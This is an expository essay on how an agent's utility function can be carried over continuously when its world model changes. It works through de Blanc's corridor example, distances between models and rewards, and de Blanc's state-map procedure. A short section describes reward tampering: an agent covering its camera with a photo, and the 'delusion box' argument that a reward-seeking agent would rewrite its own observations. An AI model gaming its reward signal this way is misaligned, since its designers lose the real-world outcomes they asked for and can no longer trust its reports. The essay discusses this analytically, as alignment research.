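# Defining continuity of values across changing world models

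## World models, values and the problem of restating them

An agent that plans ahead needs a *world model*, which describes the states its environment could be in, how actions change those states, and what the agent would observe in each. The agent's goals can then be expressed as a *utility function*, which gives each state a number for how good it is. In a chess program, the states are positions on the board, and the utility function might give 1 to every position in which the program has won and 0 to the rest.

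An agent that learns about the physical world may replace its model with a better one that has different states, and its old utility function assigns no values to those states. Before it can plan again, the agent needs a *value translation*, a rule that turns a utility function on the old model into one on the new model. Ideally, the translation is continuous, so that a small change in the model causes only a small change in values. How to define this continuity is not obvious, because it requires a measure of distance between models that may share no variables, and a second measure for values defined over different sets of states.

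Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), calls the agent's predicament an ontological crisis, using "ontology" in the computer science sense of a world model. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by how atoms move, so its utility function takes that movement as input. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, and its new model may not refer to atoms at all. Physicists can define temperature in quantum terms, so the goal can still be restated, but the old utility function does not contain that definition.

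Choosing a more precise goal does not help much. The LessWrong reference page *ontology identification* considers an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent's representation of a carbon atom may still change.

Some changes of model disturb values more than others. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), which credits de Blanc with first defining the problem, distinguishes changes of granularity, in which the new model covers the same environment in more or less detail, as when subatomic physics replaced atomic theory. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that people cope with such changes fairly well because everything humans value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like tables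 and chairs, and so can survive changes to lower-level models. The same applies to an artificial agent only if its utility function is also defined over high-level objects and the agent can still find those objects in the new model. Sometimes it can't because the objects never existed. Pärnpuu mentions the goal of locating one's sister when one has no sister, and the essay *The Pointers Problem* discusses a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Requiring continuity of values is more promising when a new model changes the level of detail than when it reveals that a valued object never existed.

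### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc works with finite state models. At each time step the agent picks an action and the model enters one of finitely many hidden states, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A table of transition probabilities for each action and one table of sensor probabilities specify the whole model. The hidden states change from one model to another, but the actions and possible readings stay the same because they belong to the agent's body.

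The agent in de Blanc's test case believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it in place. Its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in the middle. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
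| Old model, sensor reading | left end | middle | middle | right end | (none) |
| Old model, utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (none) |
| New model, sensor reading | left end | middle | middle | middle | right end |
| New model, utility | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

De Blanc considers it most plausible that the agent should still stand at the right end. One could make a weaker case for the cell next to it, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. De Blanc finds any other answer counterintuitive.

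### Why not value the observations themselves?

Actions and sensor readings remain defined whenever the model changes, so a designer could define utility over them alone and have nothing to translate. The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a general learner, which tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. Since de Blanc discussed the approach, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) has made it more flexible by letting the agent maximise any continuous utility function over histories of actions and sensor readings, instead of rewards. "Continuous" here means that a history's utility can be approximated as closely as desired from a long enough initial part of it. Some interpretation is still needed, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after finitely many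 steps, and the designer has to decide whether that represents the agent's death or ignorance about what follows.

De Blanc rejects utility over percepts for a different reason. People who build an agent care about the changes it makes to its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and it comes from an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. An agent that values the reading "right end" does as well by putting a photograph of the end wall over its camera as by walking there.

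*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) presents a more formal version of this worry, due to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They give a reward-seeking agent a "delusion box", a device that rewrites its observations. The agent can use the box to get the maximum reward of 1 whenever the box exists, so if it gives that a probability of 0.9, using the box is worth at least 0.9. If honest work brings an average reward of 0.8, ignoring the box is worth at most 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 0.82. Exploration can push the agent's confidence that the box exists towards certainty, so the agent chooses to use it. Hibbard notes that the arguments fall short of complete proofs.

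A utility function over whole histories can express more than a reward signal, and it could assign low utility to histories in which the agent tampers with its camera. But the designer needs a model of the world to identify those histories, and that model may change. Suppose the goal in the corridor is to stand one step short of the right end. Under the four-cell model, the designer assigns high utility to the history "start at the left end, step right twice". In the five-cell corridor, that history still has high utility, but it leaves the agent two steps short. The utility function is still defined, but the utility it assigns to this history was chosen using the old model and no longer fits the goal.

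Hibbard's remedy is to make utility depend on the model again. The agent first infers a model from its interactions, then computes utility from the model's states. The designer must therefore write the utility function before knowing what the model will contain. Hibbard would write it as specifications (descriptions, images, measurements) that the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but no general proof, and the proposal again raises de Blanc's question of how to carry values into a model that the designer did not write.

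### De Blanc's three requirements

De Blanc's translation runs backwards, from new states to old. A *state map*, written φ, takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, and the new state inherits the utility it finds there. The direction matters, because a map from old states to new could miss some of the new ones and leave them without a utility. The map may also be probabilistic, in which case the new state gets an average:

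U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

Here φ(t | s) is the probability that the map sends new state s to old state t. If the map sends the central cell of the long corridor to old cells 2 and 3 with probability one half each, an agent that wanted to be in old cell 3 gives the new central cell a utility of 0.5.

Any map at all yields some utility function. One that sends all five cells to old cell 4 leaves the agent content wherever it stands. De Blanc therefore sets out what a good map must satisfy:

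1. The structure of the two models determines the map, and the names of the states make no difference.
2. If the two models are isomorphic, meaning the same apart from the names of their states, the map is an isomorphism: it matches the states one to one and preserves every transition and sensor reading.
3. If the two models are nearly isomorphic, the map is nearly an isomorphism.

The corridor shows why the way utilities are carried over must not depend on names. An agent that copied utilities by cell number would assign utility 1 to new cell 4, one step short of the end. If the designer had numbered the cells from the right, the same procedure would have picked the right-hand end. The second requirement is hard to dispute and, as de Blanc concedes, may look irrelevant, since an agent has no need to replace a model with a renamed copy.

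Continuity depends on the third requirement, which says that as the two models approach isomorphism, the map between them must too. Small changes in the map then produce only small changes in the translated values, at least when utilities are bounded. For example, if the map shifts 0.05 of its probability from the old right end to the cell beside it, the translated utility drops from 1 to 0.95. But the requirement uses "nearly" twice without defining it. Four cells cannot be matched one-to-one with five, so there is no isomorphism for the map to be near. It is also unclear whether the two corridors count as nearly isomorphic. They differ by a single cell, yet an agent that starts at the left end and steps right three times will see "right end" for certain under the old model and "middle" for certain under the new one. De Blanc then selects a map by a numerical score but does not prove that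 this map meets the third requirement.

### Distance, topology and continuity

A *distance*, or metric, is one of the standard mathematical tools for making "nearly" precise. It gives every pair of things a number that is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The number is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. For two utility functions on the same four cells, one such distance is the largest gap in any one cell. The functions (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0.2, 0.9) are then 0.2 apart.

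De Blanc's argument for the third requirement implicitly uses the triangle inequality. Both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it, and therefore they should resemble each other. For example, if the old model is 0.3 from reality and the new one is 0.1 from it, the two models are at most 0.4 apart. The inference is valid, but the bound is never smaller than the old model's error, and it assumes a distance that applies to both models and to the environment itself.

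A *pseudometric* is like a metric, except that it may put different things at distance zero. If the distance between corridors is the difference in their number of cells, the old and new corridors are 1 apart, while two four-cell corridors are 0 apart even if one has a floor so slippery that half the agent's steps fail. Ignoring some differences is desirable, since De Blanc's first requirement is that a model and its renamed copy be at distance zero.

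The remaining ideas are easier to explain with models that lie between the two corridors. In these models, a step between cell 3 and the right end lands in an extra middle cell with probability p. At p = 0, an agent that starts elsewhere never enters the extra cell, so the corridor behaves like the old one. At p = 1, it is the new corridor of five. If the distance between two models is the difference in p, the models with p = 0.01, p = 0.0001 and so on converge to the old corridor. If the distance is instead the difference in √p, their distances from the old corridor are 0.1, 0.01 and so on, which are larger but still shrink to zero. Under both distances, the same sequences of models converge to the same limits, and this shared information is the *topology*. A third distance, which puts any two different models 1 apart, has a different topology, because under it the sequence never gets closer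 to the old corridor.

A translation is *continuous* if one can keep the translated values as close as one likes by keeping the models close enough. Some translations move part of the goal's value from the right end to the extra cell as p grows. The table gives the utility that remains at the right end under three of them.

| p | Linear rule, 1 − p/2 | Square-root rule, 1 − √p | Jump rule, 0.5 once p exceeds 0 |
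|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The linear and square-root rules are continuous at the old corridor. Keeping p below 0.01 holds the square-root rule within 0.1 of the original utility. The jump rule is discontinuous there because no p above zero brings it within 0.1. Whether an agent could ever have good reason to jump is a separate question. These results depend on the topology, and a poorly chosen distance can make the continuity requirement empty. If every two different models are a distance of 1 apart, even the jump rule is continuous, because the only model within 0.5 of the old corridor is the old corridor itself.

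Discontinuity can also leave an agent with no best plan. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent gets 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never does. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better. But as the wait grows, the limit is a history in which the agent never presses the button and gets zero.

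A *Lipschitz bound* is stricter than continuity because it limits the change in values to a fixed multiple of the change in model. If distance between models is measured by p, the linear rule satisfies the bound with a multiple of one half. No multiple works for the square-root rule, because its change in values is 10 times the change in model at p = 0.01 and 100 times at p = 0.0001, and this ratio grows without limit as p approaches 0. If distance is measured by √p instead, the square-root rule satisfies the bound with a multiple of exactly 1. Whether a rule meets a Lipschitz bound therefore depends on the choice between these two distances, although whether it is continuous does not.

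## Stating the definition: what has to be close to what

Suppose an agent has an old model M₀ and a utility function U₀ on its states. For every model M that the agent might adopt, a value translation T supplies a utility function T(M) on the states of M. An agent that keeps its model should keep its values, so T(M₀) is U₀ itself. Let d(M, M′) be the distance between two models, and D(U, U′) the distance between two utility functions. The usual definition of continuity then becomes:

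*T is continuous at M if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that D(T(M), T(M′)) < ε whenever d(M, M′) < δ.*

Here ε is the tolerance for the values, and δ is a tolerance for the models small enough to keep the values within ε. At M = M₀, this means that a slight revision of the old model changes the original goal only slightly. At other models, the condition applies to an agent that has already changed its model and is now refining the new one.

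Both distances have to work across different sets of states. The largest difference in utility at any one cell works as a distance between two utility functions on the same four cells, but it cannot compare (0, 0, 0, 1) with (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) until someone decides which cells correspond. D may also need to take the models into account, since a cell's utility matters to an agent only if the agent can reach that cell.

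The δ in the definition may differ from one model to another. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, list stricter versions. Uniform continuity requires the same δ to work everywhere, and a Lipschitz bound that holds everywhere implies uniform continuity. They apply these definitions to functions of the states within one model, but the definitions also work for functions between any two spaces with distances.

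### Smooth utilities, continuous translations and stable plans

Continuity of the translation is different from smoothness of the utility function over the states of a single model. In the corridor, utility jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbouring cells, yet the linear rule translates it continuously as the extra cell becomes more likely. A designer could also combine a utility that climbs steadily from cell to cell with a discontinuous translation that reverses it as soon as the model changes.

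*Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction. It studies agents that face a series of tasks with the same states and actions but different rewards and transition probabilities. To compare two tasks at a given state and action, it adds the difference in reward to the differences in transition probabilities, weighting each transition difference by the discounted value of the resulting state. A disagreement about where an action leads therefore adds little if the states in question have low value. The paper carries these differences forward through later steps and proves that the best achievable value differs between the tasks by no more than the total. This result establishes continuity across models without requiring smoothness across states. It takes the rewards in both tasks as given, so it involves no translation. *Metrics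 for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2005) instead proves continuity of optimal values across the states of one model, using a distance based on bisimulation and rewards.

The agent's best action can be unstable even when all the values are stable. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms. At first the left room is worth 0.50 and the right room 0.49. After a small revision of the model, the right room is worth 0.51 and the left room's value is unchanged. The agent now chooses the right room, even though no value has moved by more than 0.02 and the value of the best choice has risen by only 0.01. It would lose only 0.01 by still going left.

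Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves both halves of this for agents that plan over many steps. If no reward changes by more than r, no optimal value changes by more than r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that comes one step later. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 10r. But if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make either of them the only best action, so any rule that picks a single best action is discontinuous at the tie. Choosing at random between the two does not help, because the probabilities jump from one half each to 1 and 0. A weaker, one-sided property does hold. If a sequence of rewards converges and the best actions under those rewards converge to some action, that action is best under the limiting reward. Xu, who focuses on language models, also shows that adding a bonus for randomness makes the choice continuous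 but gives up some reward.

Changes in the environment can have the same effect. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of an agent that is barely faster than the treadmill it runs on. If the treadmill speeds up slightly, the agent's best policy changes abruptly.

Requiring the best action to vary continuously would therefore be too strict. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if an agent's states form a connected space and its actions are discrete, a choice of action that varies continuously with the state must be the same in every state. The same argument applies to models. As the probability p of the extra cell in the corridor goes from 0 to 1, an agent whose first step depended continuously on p could never switch from right to left.

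### Two ways to make the definition empty

A model is isolated if, for some r > 0, every other model is at least r away from it. If every model is isolated, every translation is continuous, even one that swaps the right end for the left end at the slightest change of model. This is because, with δ = r, the only model within δ of M is M itself. The jump rule was continuous for the same reason when all models were 1 apart.

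Isolation is easy to produce by accident. As Xu points out, every function on a finite set is continuous under any metric. An agent that picks its next model from a finite list therefore satisfies the definition however badly it translates. A metric that takes only whole-number values has the same effect even on an infinite collection.

A Lipschitz bound can still exclude some rules in these cases, provided the designer fixes the multiple in advance. Suppose the list contains the corridors with p = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and distance is the difference in p. The jump rule takes half the utility away from the right end as soon as p exceeds 0. That is a change of 0.5 over a distance of 0.01, so the rule needs a multiple of 50. The linear rule needs a multiple of only 0.5. With a limit of 1, the designer would accept the linear rule and reject the jump rule.

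The definition also becomes useless if the distance separates too few models, because a continuous translation must give the same values to any two models at distance zero. To prove this, suppose d(M, M′) = 0. For every ε > 0, continuity provides some δ > 0, and d(M, M′) is less than δ, so D(T(M), T(M′)) < ε. Therefore D(T(M), T(M′)) = 0.

If all models are at distance zero from one another, the lemma implies that they all have the same values, so only constant translations are continuous. "The same" here means at distance zero under D, because utility functions on different sets of states cannot be identical. Le Lan and colleagues prove the corresponding results for functions of states.

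The lemma's consequence is desirable when the distance leaves out only the names of states, since de Blanc wants names to make no difference. But if the distance leaves out anything else, the translated values can't depend on it either.

### Which differences between distances matter

Between these extremes, many distances are interchangeable. Suppose a designer replaces d with f(d), where f is strictly increasing, f(0) = 0 and f has no jump at 0, as with doubling or taking the square root. If δ was a small enough tolerance before, f(δ) is small enough now, so the same translations are continuous. Replacing D in this way doesn't change which translations are continuous either.

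Lipschitz bounds are more sensitive than continuity to the choice of distance, as the square-root rule showed. To be sure of keeping a bound when the distance changes, the designer needs the old and new distances to be *bilipschitz equivalent*, meaning each is at most a fixed multiple of the other. Even then, the constant in the bound may change. A designer who wants only continuity can choose a topology instead of a distance.

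That choice can decide whether values are continuous. *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) gives an example in which a controller repeatedly guesses a hidden position between −1 and 1. Its sensor is uninformative, and its penalty for each guess is the square of the error. The position starts at 1. In the true model, it moves at each step to 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the nth approximate model, it moves first to 1 − 1/n or −1 + 1/n, then to 0, where it stays. As n grows, the first landing points approach 1 and −1, so the models converge *weakly*, a sense in which nearby outcomes count as close. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest achievable total penalty is 9 in the true model, while in the approximations it tends to 0.9.

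*Total variation*, a stricter distance, compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. Under this distance, the approximate models never get closer to the true one, because they assign no probability to landing exactly on 1 or −1. The example therefore no longer violates continuity. Kara and Yüksel prove a Lipschitz bound for bounded costs: the lowest achievable cost changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest total variation distance over all states and actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, that multiple is 90 times the largest possible cost. Fewer sequences of models converge under the stricter distance, so continuity constrains the translation less, and not at all when every model is isolated.

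### Comparing values through shared policies

De Blanc's models have the same actions and sensor readings even when they have no states in common. A *policy*, a rule that picks each action from the readings and actions so far, can therefore run in any of them. If s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the agent passes through, the value of the policy is the average, over any chance events, of

V = 0.1 × (U(s₀) + 0.9·U(s₁) + 0.9²·U(s₂) + …)

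The factor of 0.1 makes the value exactly 1 when utility is 1 at every step. One can then define D as the largest difference, over a chosen set of policies, between a policy's value under the old model and goal and its value under the new ones. Kara and Yüksel use a difference of this form, taken over all policies that depend on observations.

Suppose the agent starts at the left end of the corridor and always goes right. In the old corridor, it reaches the right end at step 3 and stays there, for a value of 0.9³ = 0.729. In the five-cell corridor, it passes through the fourth cell at step 3 and reaches the right end at step 4. The value is 0.9⁴ = 0.656 if the translated goal is the right end, but only 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.073 if it is the fourth cell. The right end therefore looks like the better translation.

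If the agent steps right three times and then alternates left and right, it is at the right end of the old corridor at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on, which gives a value of 0.0729/(1 − 0.81) = 0.384. In the new corridor it is in the fourth cell at exactly those steps and never reaches the right end, so the fourth cell now looks like a perfect translation. The table adds a sensor-dependent policy and a third possible goal, which gives utility 1 to each of the last two cells.

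| Policy | Old goal | New: right end | New: fourth cell | New: either of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.073 | 0.729 |
| Three steps right, then alternate left and right | 0.384 | 0 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Three steps right, then keep right if the sensor reads "right end", otherwise go left | 0.729 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.073 |

The set of policies determines which translation is closest to the old goal. The next table gives the largest difference from the old value for each of several sets.

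| Policies compared | Right end | Fourth cell | Either of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "always go right" | 0.073 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Only "three steps right, then alternate" | 0.384 | 0 | 0 |
| All fixed sequences of actions | 0.384 | 0.656 | 0.311 |
| All policies, including those that use the sensor | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.656 |

De Blanc's preferred answer, the right end, does not come first in any row. It comes last when the set includes all policies, because a policy can then use a difference in sensor readings to do well in one corridor and badly in the other. At step 3, the sensor reads "right end" in the old corridor and "middle" in the new one.

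A more serious problem is that the measure can give a better score to a goal that makes the agent indifferent between policies. The old values of all policies lie between 0 and 0.729. A translation that gives every new cell a utility of 0.3645 makes every policy worth 0.3645, so no policy's value changes by more than that. Over all policies, this goal is closer to the old one than any of the three in the table, yet it gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another.

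One possible response is to compare fewer policies. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that we should distinguish models only with respect to the policies and functions we will actually use with them. According to *Deciding What to Model* (2022), more models count as equivalent as these sets shrink, and only the true model is left when the sets include all policies and all functions of the states. Limiting the policies this way is hard for value translation, because the policies an agent will actually use depend on its translated goal, which the comparison is meant to assess.

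The distance-zero lemma also limits which distances between models a designer can combine with this D. Take the slippery four-cell corridor, in which half of all steps fail. With utilities unchanged, always going right is worth 0.548 there, compared with 0.729 in the corridor without slipping. If d compares only the number of cells, the two corridors are at distance zero, so a continuous translation would have to change the slippery corridor's utilities to restore the old value of every policy in the set. A d that also accounts for slipperiness would be more sensible.

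### Measuring the loss from a changed goal

One can measure how much the agent would lose, as judged by the original goal, if it pursued the translated goal, instead of comparing values directly. A small difference in values guarantees a small loss. Suppose every policy's value changes by at most ε. The best policy under the original goal is then worth at most ε less under the translated goal, where the new best policy is worth at least as much. Judging that new policy by the original goal lowers its value by at most another ε. The total loss is therefore at most 2ε even if the best action has changed completely, which is why the jump between the two rooms was harmless.

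The converse does not hold, because a translation can change values substantially without any loss. In the corridor, the best fixed sequence of actions for reaching the new right end is to always go right. This earns 0.729 in the old corridor, which is the maximum, so the loss is zero. One of the best sequences for reaching the fourth cell is to alternate left and right after the third step, which earns 0.384 in the old corridor, a loss of 0.345. These losses match de Blanc's intuition. The indifferent translation also has a loss, because it makes all policies equally good and the agent might choose one worth nothing.

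The calculation has two weaknesses. It evaluates the agent's plans in a model that the agent has rejected, because the new model doesn't contain the original goal. It also depends on how the agent breaks ties. Several sequences are equally good for the fourth cell, and their losses range from 0.311 to 0.590. If policies may use the sensor, ties affect even the right-end goal. The new model rules out a reading of "right end" at step 3, so a policy can be optimal in that model whatever it does after such a reading, including turning back.

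### Distances between reward functions

Machine learning researchers have developed distances between reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to each step, so utilities on states are a special case. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why comparing these numbers directly is misleading. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly but doesn't change how they rank policies. Conversely, the reward functions εR and −εR are almost equal when ε is small, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

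*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC that ignores some differences of this kind. EPIC first removes *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the states. Along a path these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change which policies are best. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting reward functions over a chosen distribution of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The paper also proves that the loss from optimising one reward, as judged by the other, is at most a multiple of this distance. The multiple is larger if the chosen distribution gives little weight to the steps that optimal policies take.

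EPIC does not depend on which transitions are possible in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where they are inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses the environment's transition probabilities.

STARC also removes potential shaping, along with differences that average out over the possible next states, and then scales the result to a standard size before measuring the distance. Two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, relative to the range of achievable values. Any other pseudometric with these properties is bilipschitz equivalent to it. In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random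 environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

The rescaling in STARC affects which translations are continuous. Suppose a translation keeps the goal at the right end but lowers its utility to 1 − p as p goes from 0 to 1. The values of policies shrink gradually, but if we ignore any changes in the model itself, the STARC distance between these utility functions is zero until p reaches 1, when the agent becomes indifferent and the distance jumps.

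Neither EPIC nor STARC can compare the old goal with the new one directly. EPIC assumes that both reward functions have the same states and actions, and STARC also assumes the same transition probabilities and starting distribution. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) notes that transferring knowledge between tasks with different states requires a function that maps the new task's states to the old task's. In the corridor, such a map could assign the old utilities to the five new cells, and either distance could then compare the result with the translated goal. But if the same map also produced the translated goal, the two functions would be identical and the distance would be zero for any map, even one that sends all five cells to the old right end.

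### Searching over all ways to pair the states

Anbouhi, Mio and Okutan (2023), in *On Metrics for Analysis of Functional Data on Geometric Domains*, compare functions on different sets without fixing a map in advance. Each set must have its own distance, and a function's values at two points may differ by no more than the distance between those points. Each way of pairing the points of the two sets, with every point used at least once, gets a score equal to the larger of two numbers: the biggest difference in function value within a pair, and half the biggest difference between the distance separating two points and the distance separating their partners. The distance between the functions is the lowest score over all such pairings.

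In the corridor, the distance between two cells is the number of steps between them. One pairing matches each old end with the corresponding new end, the second cells with each other, and the old third cell with both the third and fourth new cells. It changes no distance by more than 1. If the translated goal is the right end, this pairing also preserves utilities, so its cost is 0.5. No pairing has a lower cost, because the new corridor is one step longer. If the translated goal is the fourth cell, the lowest cost is 1. Any pairing that preserves utilities must match the old right end with the new fourth cell alone, and the new right end with some other old cell, which changes at least one distance by 2.

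This result matches de Blanc's intuition and does not depend on a choice of policies. But standing at the left end also has a cost of 0.5, because one can pair the cells in reverse order. The number of steps between two cells is the same in both directions, so this distance does not distinguish the two ends. To rule out the reversed goal, the pairing must also match cells by what the agent would observe in them and where its actions would take it.

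## Choosing the map between old and new states

De Blanc's procedure can distinguish the two ends of the corridor, because it matches cells by their sensor readings and transitions.

### The procedure step by step

De Blanc writes a model's probability tables as matrices with one column per state. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, and the model has a sensor matrix A. The old corridor has two 4 × 4 transition matrices, one for each action, and a 3 × 4 sensor matrix. In the new corridor, these matrices are 5 × 5 and 3 × 5. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 marks the new one.

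The state map φ is then a 4 × 5 matrix with one column per new cell. Since an isomorphism also works in reverse, de Blanc adds a second map from old cells to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. To predict the result of a step to the right from a new cell, we can translate the cell into old cells with φ, apply the old model's transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The same applies to the sensors, but their readings need no translation, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

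De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which compares a true distribution p with an approximation q. He treats the columns of the original matrices as true and adds up the divergences of all columns. If the true outcome is certain, the divergence is just −ln q, where q is the probability that the approximation gives to that outcome. It is 0 if q is 1, 0.69 if q is one half, and infinite if q is 0. The best maps minimise the total:

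Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms. These products are undefined because A₀ has three rows, one per reading, while φ⁻¹ has four columns, one per old cell. The paper's prose describes the version given here.

The sensor terms rule out a map that reverses the corridor. A map that sends the new left end to the old right end predicts the reading "right end" where the true reading is "left end", so its score is infinite.

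De Blanc searches for good maps by hill-climbing. The program starts from random maps and makes small changes that improve the score until it can find no more. The result is a local optimum, which may not be the best pair of maps overall. The program found several local optima in the corridor, and de Blanc published the best result from 10 runs.

### The published maps for the corridor

The first table gives φ.

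| New cell | To old cell 1 | To old cell 2 | To old cell 3 | To old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second gives φ⁻¹.

| Old cell | To new cell 1 | To new cell 2 | To new cell 3 | To new cell 4 | To new cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
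| 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the new right end maps to the old right end, so it gets utility 1 and every other cell gets 0. De Blanc considered this answer the most plausible.

The maps simulate the central cell less well. Suppose the agent steps right from new cell 3. The map φ places the agent in old cell 2 or 3, each with probability about one half, and the step takes it to old cell 3 or 4. Translating back gives new cell 4, the true destination, a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or 0.36. This one column adds −ln 0.36, or 1.02, to the score.

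De Blanc remarks that mapping from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is true of the two end cells, but the central cell returns to itself with probability 0.276, and goes to cell 2 with probability 0.360 and to cell 4 with probability 0.355. Some loss is unavoidable when five cells are mapped through four, because the five probabilities of returning to the starting cell can add up to at most 4.

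The loss can change an agent's goal. Suppose an agent with the five-cell model wants to stand in the central cell, cell 3. It adopts the four-cell model and then returns to the five-cell one, translating its values with these maps each time. Cells 2, 3 and 4 end up with utilities of 0.270, 0.276 and 0.283, so the agent now slightly prefers cell 4 to the cell it originally wanted.

The published maps also seem to fall slightly short of the optimum. They score about 6.88 with the corrected formula, while a more symmetric pair does better, scoring 6.79. That pair splits the central cell evenly and sends old cell 2 to new cells 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.71 and 0.29, and old cell 3 to new cells 4 and 3 with the same probabilities. The search may have stopped early, or the program may have used a different formula. The difference doesn't affect the translated goal in the corridor, but it shows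 that the result of a numerical search can depend on when it stops.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the models use time steps of different lengths, or when the states are continuous.

### The staircase objection

Translating through a map can lose part of a goal when the new model is more detailed. Suppose an agent believes that a line has 10 positions, numbered 0 to 9, and its utility is its position. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious map sends new positions 0 to 9 to old position 0, new positions 10 to 19 to old position 1, and so on. The translated utility is therefore 3 at every position from 30 to 39, then jumps to 4 at position 40. An agent at position 30 gains no utility by moving to 39, although its original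 goal was to get as far along the line as possible.

One remedy is to choose the utility function more directly. The designer assigns each possible utility function a prior probability, before considering the old goal. The agent then picks the most probable function whose average over each block of ten new positions equals the old utility of that block. If the prior favours straight lines, position y gets a utility of y/10 − 0.45, which averages 3 over positions 30 to 39. A prior could also favour simple functions, or functions that respect the symmetries of the new model. But to choose a prior, the designer has to decide in advance how the agent's values should generalise.

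De Blanc's method can meet this objection because its maps are probabilistic, so the translated utility need not jump. If new position 37 maps to old position 3 with probability 0.3 and to old position 4 with probability 0.7, its utility is 3.7. Under the same rule, utility rises steadily up to position 90 and then stays at 9, because an average of old utilities cannot exceed the highest of them. The remedy with a prior has no such limit and gives the last position a utility of 9.45.

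The published map already smooths the utilities somewhat. If the old corridor's four cells have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new central cell gets a utility of 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 2, or about 1.5. The five new cells then have utilities of 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, so utility still rises with every step to the right, though not by equal amounts.

It is less clear that the procedure would find a smooth map for the line of 100 positions. If each action moves the agent by one position in both models, crossing one position in the old model takes ten steps in the new one, so the transition matrices no longer match well. De Blanc leaves this problem of different time steps open.

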